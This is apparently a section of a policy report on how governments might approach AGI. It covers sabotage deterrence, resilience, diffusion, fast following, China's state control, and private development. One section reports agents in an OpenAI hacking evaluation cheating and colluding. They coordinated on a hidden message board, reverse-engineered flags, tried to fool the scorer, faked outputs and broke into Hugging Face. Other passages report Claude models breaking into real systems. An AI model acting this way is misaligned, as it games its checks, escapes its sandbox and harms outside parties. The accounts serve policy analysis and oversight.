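RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as players in a game. When they play once, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Governments may therefore prepare to sabotage each other whatever anyone recommends, but that doesn't mean they should make sabotage a doctrine. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a warning he and his colleagues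 made about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so nervously that it could easily misread what it sees.

Some people would keep the threat but draw the line much earlier. MIRI suggests drawing it at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor than automated research. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which humanity puts off superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public, and deliberately enters a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". An earlier line solves much of the detection problem, but countries would have to give up, or at least postpone, some of the benefits of advanced AI along with its dangers.

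### Making the country hard to attack

Under Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and get better at countering new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. It would not try to win the race or slow it down.

The reasoning comes from the Cold War. If a country could destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in one surprise attack, both sides would have a reason to strike first in a crisis. The danger eases when each side has weapons that can survive an attack, for instance in submarines, and still retaliate, because neither side then gains by striking first or has to hurry. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses this logic because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, while MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to launch one.

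The AI equivalent of a submarine is less obvious, but it would have to be some combination of protected data centres, spare capacity, working cyber defences and armed forces that can adapt quickly. If a rival knew that it couldn't disable these and that the United States would soon counter any new weapon, a lead of a few months would be worth much less to it. The United States would also have less reason to panic about being behind.

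Mazarr's own proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, is similar. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence and keep investing so that it didn't fall decisively behind. Above all, it would disperse and conceal parts of its AI infrastructure, improve cybersecurity, and practise running essential services when systems fail. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. If he is right, no single moment would give one country the chance to dominate the rest, and the more likely danger is a series of separate incidents, such as an AI-designed pathogen or an attack on infrastructure.

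An anonymous blog review of Rideout, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists some of what the government would need, including a new Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, which would monitor rivals' progress and watch for destabilising military uses. The reviewer doubts that all this would be "relatively low-cost", as Frelinger and Mueller describe it. Duplicating and dispersing data centres is expensive, and companies own most of them. New agencies might also slow decisions down.

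The reviewer's main objection is that AGI, unlike nuclear warheads, might improve itself. A country could survive the transition with its data centres intact but still be defeated later, because each countermeasure would be out of date before it was ready.

This seems right about conventional and economic power, but it's less convincing about survival, since Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would hold. So Rideout protects a nuclear-armed country fairly well against conquest, but much less against becoming poor and unimportant.

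Frelinger and Mueller's proposal to protect American data centres also conflicts directly with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable", because a heavily protected one looks like a bid for dominance. The anonymous reviewer worries that Beijing could see American hardening as preparation to break away. A government has to decide whether it fears an attack on its own AI more than a rival's project that it can't stop.

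### Getting more out of AI

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the United States is preparing for the wrong race. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he contrasts a sprint to AGI over the next few years with a "diffusion marathon", in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies. In an interview, *China vs. USA* (2026), he says the marathon will last decades.

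His case is largely historical. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) outlines his research on Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, which found that the countries that gained lasting power were those that put new technology to wide use, and they weren't always the inventors. French and German engineers, for example, had an early lead in cars, but the European car stayed a niche product. CSIS's *It’s Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption* notes that roads were poor, costs were high, and firms like Daimler produced less than one vehicle per worker.

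Judging countries by how well they spread technology, rather than how well they invent it, can also change how strong a rival looks. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a US Senate committee that China was "far from being a science and technology superpower" by this measure. China has since put much of its effort into spreading technology, and Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes a "diffusion-forward" strategy of deploying AI across many parts of the physical economy.

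Widespread use of AI helps defence mostly indirectly, by making the economy richer. Armed forces also have to adopt AI, and Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts this as a separate race from those to innovate and to use AI in the economy. Wide use may also help a country catch up technically, because in Sytsma's model use improves quality.

The weakness in Ding's argument is that gradual adoption over decades won't help against a military breakthrough that takes a year. A country also can only spread the AI it has access to. The argument is strong if AGI turns out to be like electricity or the car, but people who expect a decisive advantage think it will be different, and we can't tell from history whether they are right.

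#### Keeping the benefits

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), argues that countries should compete on how much benefit they get from AI after subtracting the damage from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another. AI agents add speed and unpredictability to systems that were already complicated and interdependent.

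If costs are high enough, a slightly more careful country can overtake one that started first. In Jackson's example, both countries get the same benefit from AI, but the later one has 5% lower costs. Call the yearly benefit b, the first country's yearly cost c and its head start T years. The second country's total gain catches up after

T × (b − 0.95c) / 0.05c years,

counting from when the first country began. Suppose b is 100, c is 90 and T is 3. The first country keeps 10 a year and the second keeps 14.5, so the second draws level in a little under ten years. If c is 102, the first country loses 2 a year while the second gains 3.1.

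But if c is only 50, the second country needs 63 years. A 5% saving makes much difference only when damage cancels nearly all the benefits. The example also assumes that a head start brings no further advantage. If the leader's gains compound, as they do in many of Sytsma's simulations, the second country may never catch up.

Jackson gives two further reasons why a late start might help. Followers can learn from the leader's mistakes, and they don't have to pay off the enormous cost of being first. He adds that followers have reason to prepare even if they don't use much AI themselves, because the damage may spread across borders, leaving them with harm from other countries' AI and few of the benefits.

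Much of the preparation is mundane. A company can limit how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake doesn't produce thousands of them. Operators of power and telephone networks can keep a way to run them without AI. Data centres can develop ways to shut off one customer's misbehaving system without shutting down everyone else's. Jackson also suggests a public reporting scheme modelled on the "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism.

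Private firms and infrastructure operators would do most of this work, but they may do too little because a careless firm's AI can still harm a careful one. That gives the government a reason to coordinate their efforts or set minimum rules.

### Staying close behind

A country could also let its rival do the expensive work and then copy the result. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that new weapons have always spread quickly to countries able to build them, and that AI will probably spread even faster because digital technology is relatively easy to copy. If so, being first brings only small, temporary gains.

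In 2026, open-weight models trailed the best models by a few months, which fits this view. But fast following takes a lot of preparation, and a country that starts preparing only once its rival has AGI will be too late.

Computing power is probably the hardest requirement to meet. A country could download or steal the weights of an AGI and still be far behind if it had only enough chips to run a thousand copies while its rival ran a million. Chips and power stations take time to build or buy, so the government would have to get them in advance. Export controls could make this impossible for some countries.

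A country also needs researchers good enough to work out what the leader has done. DeepSeek's developers credited much of R1's low cost to better algorithms. A country without such researchers couldn't make much use of a stolen idea. The researchers have to be working on advanced AI already, since nobody can train a team like that in a few months.

The government also needs good intelligence, especially if the leading company keeps its best model for its own use. MAIM's detection problems apply here too, but mistakes are less dangerous. A false alarm wastes money on chips and researchers, whereas under MAIM it could start a war.

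A country whose ally leads in AI may be able to use that ally's models and build very little itself. This is cheap, but the ally can withdraw access, as the export-control order against Anthropic showed. Open-weight models run on the country's own computers and publicly funded national models are less exposed to this risk, though both may be less capable.

All of this gets harder if the leading country tries to prevent it. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats the ease of catching up as one of the main things a strategy depends on. When catching up is hard, the leader has more reason to protect its chips and know-how, so followers would face the tightest restrictions when they were least able to manage alone.

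Fast following is therefore most realistic for a country already near the front, but in that position it starts to look like racing. A government with enough chips and researchers to catch up within months could also use them to take the lead, and its rival would have to guess which it intended.

None of these strategies requires a government to own an AI developer, but they do require other things, and for sabotage and Rideout many of those are military.

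| Strategy | Own | Fund | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sabotage (MAIM)** | Cyber and conventional weapons that can reach a rival's data centres | Spying on AI projects, ways to verify agreements, domestic chip production | Attacks on rival projects, controls on chip exports, limits on its own country's AI projects |
| **Rideout** | Armed forces and weapons that can survive an attack | Protection and spare capacity for data centres, defences against AI-enabled weapons | Rapid military responses, perhaps security rules for private data centres |
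| **Diffusion** | Very little beyond the AI it uses itself | Adoption across the economy and in government | Adoption within its own agencies and armed forces |
| **Resilience to AI accidents** | Backup systems for public services | Emergency response and incident reporting | Perhaps minimum rules for infrastructure operators |
| **Fast following** | Intelligence services, perhaps some computing power | Chips, electricity and researchers, where companies don't supply enough | Intelligence gathering, agreements on access to allies' models |

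## How far does China's government direct its AGI effort?

China's government has many ways to influence the companies that build the country's best AI models, but as of December 2026 there is no public evidence that it is running a project to build AGI. Its plans focus mostly on using AI in industry and public services. However, it could take much more control, and other countries might not find out immediately.

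People who want the US government to push for AGI often argue that China's government already does. When the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended an American AGI programme in 2024, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

### What Beijing has asked for

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 it added the AI+ Initiative, which sets targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a USCC staff paper, describes widespread adoption as the "central organizing principle" of Chinese AI policy.

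More recent plans are similar. The industry ministry wants more than 20,000 large software companies to have AI development platforms by 2028, as well as 100 flagship applications of AI agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). Both targets measure how widely companies use AI, not how capable the models are.

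Some government plans use a term that can mean AGI. In 2023 the city of Beijing published measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translates as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general AI". Luong argues that in Chinese documents the term means broadly capable AI, often for raising productivity, and not necessarily AI that matches human intelligence. But Chinese researchers also use it for AGI in the usual sense, so the term alone doesn't show which one an official means.

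Two state-backed institutes openly pursue AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, counts both as national AGI programmes. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) does basic research and trains researchers. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) works on safe and controllable AGI and draws heavily on cognitive science and neuroscience. In 2023 BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun, urged the government to treat AGI as the modern equivalent of China's nuclear bomb and satellite programmes. So the idea of a national AGI project has influential supporters in China, but Zhu evidently didn't think the government had yet given AGI that priority.

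China's strongest models come from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), not from either institute. BAAI probably contributes to their work mainly through shared tools, including open datasets and FlagOS, software that lets AI models run on different manufacturers' chips. FlagOS supports 35 chips from 21 manufacturers, according to Jeong's *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (2026).

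### Which instruments reach the leading companies?

Public money reaches them in several ways. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half, Luong writes, and the government subsidises customers who use Chinese models. Even with cheap electricity, data centres in those regions were running at only 20–30% of capacity. China also has a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that one of the fund's key targets is "embodied AI", meaning robots and other AI that acts in the physical world.

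None of this comes close to American private spending. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas the four biggest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Even if the whole venture fund went to computing power for AI, most of that gap would remain. Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) puts China's total AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops at the end of June, but this capacity is spread across the country, and no single developer could use it all for training.

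The state also owns shares in AI companies such as Z.ai, which has raised money from the investment arms of several city governments. An ordinary minority stake brings some influence but no veto. "Golden shares" combine a tiny stake, often 1%, with special rights such as a board seat. A fund linked to China's internet regulator acquired one in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021, and a similar fund later acquired one in an Alibaba subsidiary. The regulator was probably interested mainly in online content, and it isn't clear that such shares give officials any say over how a company trains its models.

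Since 2023, every company offering generative AI to the Chinese public has had to register its models with the internet regulator first. This gives officials control over what a chatbot may say, but not over research inside the company. Regulators have also discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips, which creates demand for Chinese ones. In 2025, the press reported that officials had advised AI executives to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees faced limits on using their passports.

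Beijing's power over companies is clearest when they deal with foreigners. In 2026 it tried to block Meta from buying Manus, an AI agent start-up with Chinese roots, according to the USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026). OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that in July the commerce ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of their model weights.

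Then in October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The rules would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for defence and critical infrastructure. Exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities, could need permission. Chan Ho-him (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, names two models over that size, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max.

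The draft has large exceptions. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and the controls wouldn't cover technology already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry also promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. The public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register some overseas transfers since the day the draft came out.

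These rules would give Beijing real influence over who gets the weights of China's best models. But they wouldn't meet the IAPS researchers' test for a state-led project, and there is no public evidence that Beijing decides when Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot starts or stops developing a model, or that it acquires the resulting models.

However, the Chinese government's formal powers are a poor guide to how much control it has over companies. The National Intelligence Law requires organisations to help with intelligence work, and a company that refused a direct instruction from the Communist Party could hardly expect a court to protect it. The government could therefore take over the direction of a private project much faster than the US government could, so the lack of a state-led project today is only weak evidence that there won't be one next year.

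### Is China racing to AGI?

In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China made a strong case that the state directs the developers of Chinese models, who they wrote increasingly "answer to Beijing". They point out that the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power allow leading developers to bear heavy losses. The Special Competitive Studies Project goes further and argues that China is "more organized to pursue AGI" than the United States.

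The committees' evidence shows a lot of state support, but mostly for a different goal. They accuse Beijing of spreading cheap models to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They also contrast America's race to build superintelligence with China's use of "stolen intelligence" to catch up, meaning training on the outputs of American models. A government that wanted sole control of a decisive technology would be unlikely to encourage its companies to publish the weights. But it could let them publish some models and keep better ones back, and AsiaOne mentions that the July talks covered unreleased models. The committees also received classified briefings, so they may know more than they could publish.

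Kyle Chan told Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers is to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy, "not to achieve AGI." Some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about building AGI, but Chan thinks officials and most of the industry care more about making models efficient, getting people to use them and putting AI into physical products.

How China uses its scarce chips seems to support him. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably pool them in one or two projects, but China's are spread among competing companies. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that the founder of MiniMax, a start-up, called limited computing power the biggest constraint on building its new M4 model. State-owned China Telecom trained a model on 8,192 Huawei chips, while Meituan, a private food-delivery company, used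 50,000 Chinese chips for one of its models, about six times as many. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) calls the competition between China's AI companies "brutal".

The timing of the export rules suggests that officials are reacting to the companies rather than directing them. The government proposed the rules in October 2026, the same month that Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which soon ranked as the world's best open-weight model.

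Chipmaking is the exception. Kyle Chan describes China's drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors as "Manhattan Project-like". Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories and equipment makers, and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. But this isn't conclusive evidence of a state-directed AGI effort, because a country would want its own advanced chips whether it planned to build AGI or to automate its factories.

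The main weakness of the adoption reading is that China's government may say adoption matters more because its companies can't compete on scale. By Luong's figures, Alibaba trained its largest model of 2025 with about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, while xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, or 33 times as many. Luong leaves open whether China prefers its approach or took it out of necessity. If it was necessity, policy could change once China makes enough chips of its own.

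Some researchers prefer a description between the two. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, uses the term "managed pluralism" for a mix of many competing companies and a state that sets limits on all of them. That seems about right on the public evidence. But whatever the government wants, a Chinese company could still reach AGI without instruction from Beijing. An American planner who worries about being second has to worry about that too, though a state-run American project would be an odd response to a rival that has no such project.

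### How good was the commission's evidence?

Critics of the USCC's 2024 report noted that it gave little support for the claim of a race. Its 793 pages mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States build it. The report also contained basic mistakes, such as describing OpenAI as a model and referring to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

According to SpaceNews, the report emphasizes China's state-led investment and "techno-nationalist" strategies in AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and space. That is evidence that the government wants to lead in technology generally, but it falls well short of showing that China is racing to build AGI.

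Commissioner Michael Kuiken defended the recommendation in an interview with Axios in early 2025, after DeepSeek's success surprised Washington. He argued that the United States should assume China might be further ahead than it looks, and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to find out. This is a reasonable argument for watching China closely and keeping some options ready, but a poor one for racing, because it would apply equally well if China were doing nothing. An American crash programme based on a mistaken guess could also give Beijing a reason to start its own.

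The commission has since published much more about Chinese AI, but mostly on other topics. Luong's March 2026 paper undercuts the 2024 claim by distinguishing China's "general AI" from AGI and describing adoption as central to Chinese strategy. An August brief covered China's efforts to turn data into an economic asset. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* has one chapter on data and another on China's bid to control the AI industry from chips to model weights.

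Better evidence is hard to get. In July 2026 a USCC delegation made the commission's first visit to China in seven years, but Kuiken complained that it couldn't arrange many of the meetings it wanted, the news site Guancha reported in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology, told reporters that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder.

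### What would reveal a secret or newly centralized project?

China can keep a large technical project fairly quiet. Kyle Chan cites a Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, chipmaking equipment that Western export controls keep out of China. An AGI project would be harder to hide if it needed a lot of computing power, but the clues it left would still be ambiguous.

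Chips are probably the best place to look for a hidden project. Chan expects Huawei to make about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026 and Cambricon another 500,000. If analysts could trace most of these to known buyers, the rest would be a rough upper limit on what a hidden project could use, apart from smuggled chips and older stock. It would be a worrying sign if private developers ran shorter of chips while Chinese production rose, especially if a large new data centre with no obvious customers appeared at the same time.

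Researchers' publications and job moves can also reveal a secret government project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If leading researchers at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot stopped publishing or left for unnamed employers within a few months of each other, it could mean that China had started a secret AGI project. One company going quiet would be much weaker evidence, since American companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

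Chinese companies might also stop releasing the weights of their best models. Before October 2026, this would have been a fairly strong warning sign of an AGI project, but the new export controls could have the same effect even if no such project exists. It would be stronger evidence if the companies also stopped offering their best models to customers inside China.

The most direct evidence of state control would be that officials had gained the power to approve or stop individual training runs, merge several companies' research teams, or require a developer to hand over a finished model. Any of these would bring China closer to a state-led project under the IAPS test, but outsiders could miss all of them if the work went on in a company's existing data centres. They might be able to find out only from spies or defectors.

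Washington can also ask Beijing about a suspicious data centre. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Beijing could lie, but an innocent explanation would be useful if American intelligence could check it.

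## What happens when governments leave AGI to companies?

If governments stay out, companies will probably build AGI quickly but spend less on safety and security than the public would want. In 2026 some companies held back even though no law required it, but their pauses were short and they decided how much outsiders could see. Governments are also unlikely to stay out completely once AI matters for war, though they won't necessarily take over the work.

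### The case for staying out

In June 2026, politicians were proposing several forms of state ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wanted the government to own half of each large AI company. In an R Street Institute commentary that month, Adam Thierer objected that all such plans rest on the belief that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

His central argument is that market competition reveals things officials can't know in advance. Companies try different approaches to AI, customers drop the bad products, and new firms replace those that guessed wrong. If the government part-owned the industry, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a general version of this argument in 1945, when he wrote that no central planner can have all the knowledge an economy depends on because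 it is scattered among so many people.

Competition also holds down prices and exposes mistakes. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a company that charged far too much would risk losing customers to them. Rivals and customers also have good reasons to look for faults in a company's models, whereas an agency that judges a model it built has a reason to overlook them.

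Companies and politicians could also use the government's power for their own benefit. Established companies can lobby for rules that newcomers can't afford to follow, and politicians can reward firms that please them. Thierer says AI companies are among those proposing closer ties with the state, which fits this worry. He also fears for free speech. Many people who don't share his faith in markets also fear concentrated state power.

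Some history supports Thierer. The US government took over the telephone network in 1918 as a war measure, and long-distance rates rose by about a fifth within six months, though wartime inflation was also raising costs. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Dario Amodei (2026) now wants to slow AI down, but he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling advanced ones. The internet is a harder case for Thierer because it began as a US military research network, but the government mostly sponsored early research and later let private firms build on it, rather than controlling its development centrally.

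Thierer accepts some role for government, including broad-based taxes and regulations that apply generally. Courts could still award damages to people harmed by AI, prosecutors could pursue fraud and hacking, and the armed forces could buy AI as they buy other software.

So his argument is strongest against officials picking firms and designs. It is much weaker against, for example, requiring every frontier developer to protect its model weights from theft, because a government can require that without knowing which design will win.

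### Why companies might do too little

A company pays for its own safety measures, but strangers bear much of the damage if those measures fail. Suppose that delaying a model by six weeks would prevent $1 billion of expected damage, and that the company would bear a tenth of that damage, or $100 million, through lawsuits and lost customers. If it delayed alone, it would lose $300 million of business to rivals, so it wouldn't delay. Most of that $300 million would only move from one company to another, so society would lose much less from the delay than the company would.

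If all the companies delayed together, each might lose only $60 million and all would be better off, so an agreement would be enough. But if each company bore only a twentieth of the damage, or $50 million, none would want even a joint delay, and the government would have to change the companies' incentives through liability or regulation.

Even an agreement between AI companies may need the government's help. Amodei points out that some kinds of coordination between them are legally difficult, and competition law is an obvious obstacle.

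Thierer's side can answer that courts should make companies pay for more of the damage they cause. That would work for ordinary accidents but would work badly for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and paying damages won't get stolen model weights back.

Reputation can also push companies to act responsibly. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had won them over. He writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this. He calls this a "race to the top", but he also thinks the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and wants legislation.

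Market pressure has less effect on AI that companies don't sell, because customers can't reject a model they never see. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that build them. If those systems speed up AI research, the leading company may prefer to keep them to itself. Stix and colleagues found that governance of this internal use "appears absent".

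### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 shows what can go wrong before a model reaches customers. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should have kept it apart from the others.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes an agent that decided it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up a message board in a shared software cache. Within four hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which let them cheat on any task.

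The agents wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated, so they spent days trying to fool it. Some ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the others. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked command outputs, though these were all tests that a reader could easily spot.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this cheating. One agent found login credentials for the site and later designed a malicious dataset that made the site's server share unrelated files. Of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 joined in, most often to learn how the scorer worked.

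This is close to a textbook case of a company's activity harming an outsider, since OpenAI ran the test for its own purposes and Hugging Face suffered the break-in. OpenAI also hadn't released the main model involved, so no customer could have discouraged its use by going elsewhere.

It's less clear what would have prevented the attack. OpenAI was unusually open in giving the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. But it limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators also couldn't experiment on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

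Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A single incident can't confirm that forecast.

Companies other than OpenAI had this kind of problem too. The Decoder reported that METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, in a risk assessment that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined voluntarily. The record also doesn't show that a government would have done better. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unsanctioned behaviour by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in one of the institute's cybersecurity tests.

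### How much do companies let outsiders see?

Outside scrutiny helped Anthropic find a security incident it had missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems on three occasions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed some transcripts, and staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Those transcripts revealed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

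In all four cases Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the test wrongly. A company wants to fix this kind of mistake for its own sake, and Anthropic eventually found all four, but the January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's own account of its risks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that, as of July, there was a low risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody had intended. But they agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

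Anthropic could have vetoed this review but removed nothing from it, so companies will sometimes publish criticism they could suppress. However, the review can't show how well Anthropic's safeguards work in practice, because Jurkovic and colleagues had access only to the company's internal report. Their reassurance will also become less applicable as models become more capable.

METR got much more access for its next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The public can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic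 redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. That may well be true, but it complicates Thierer's argument, because the competition that gives rivals a reason to look for a company's mistakes also gives the company a reason to hide the evidence they would need.

### What the pauses were worth

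OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. In August, Axios reported a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, when the company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. A company in a close race can evidently pause when something goes wrong. But OpenAI had a serious incident before either pause, and we can't tell from two short pauses whether it would accept one that lasted months.

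Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, without an incident to prompt the delay. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, or how well its goals match what its developers intend. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he is ready to extend the delay if progress isn't good enough by January.

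Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, notes that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The company can use any better methods it finds when training starts, so it should recover most of the lost time.

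Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate also doesn't measure how well Anthropic uses the six weeks. If Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal, the pause could be worth a lot even if it hardly slows AI down.

Lifland expects a larger effect from another Anthropic experiment, in which the company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Continuing this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would add about two months. If these very uncertain estimates are right, a long pause in one training run may matter less than a short limit on every new model.

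A voluntary pause also depends on the company continuing to want it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to slow or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

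Anthropic has given up revenue for safety, but a promise that it can withdraw gives its rivals little reason to slow down too. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September has the same weakness. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

### Would staying out last?

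Armed forces depend on steel, electricity, computers and jet engines, and private companies make most of them. The government buys what it needs and keeps the final steps secret, such as how to turn engines and electronics into a stealth bomber. If AGI is like electricity, a government could let companies build it and protect only the military systems that use it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, predicted in 2024 that the national security state would end up in charge of AGI research, much as it took charge of the atomic bomb. His prediction is more plausible if a trained model is already close to being a weapon, as it may be for cyberattacks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been given hacking exercises, but they broke into a real company without anyone building a military system around them. Using AI to command a fleet would take far more military knowledge and equipment,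 most of which governments already control.

The government's 1918 takeover of the telephone network supports both sides. It went badly, as Thierer would expect, and the government returned the network to its owners in 1919. But the takeover happened because the country was at war, despite a general preference for private business.

The US government was already moving away from a hands-off approach in 2026. Officials discussed taking shares in AI companies and used export controls against Anthropic. Some of the pressure to intervene came from the industry. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including ones that companies use only internally. Lifland agrees, despite expecting "many huge problems", because he doesn't trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

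Private development could therefore last, but the government probably won't stay out of it entirely. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns that Congress can take several years to act, and AI could change enormously in that time. If a crisis comes before Congress has passed any rules, the president will have to improvise with existing powers. Anyone who shares Thierer's fear of political control has good reason to want a few narrow rules in place before a crisis.

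## How far can a government steer developers it does not own?

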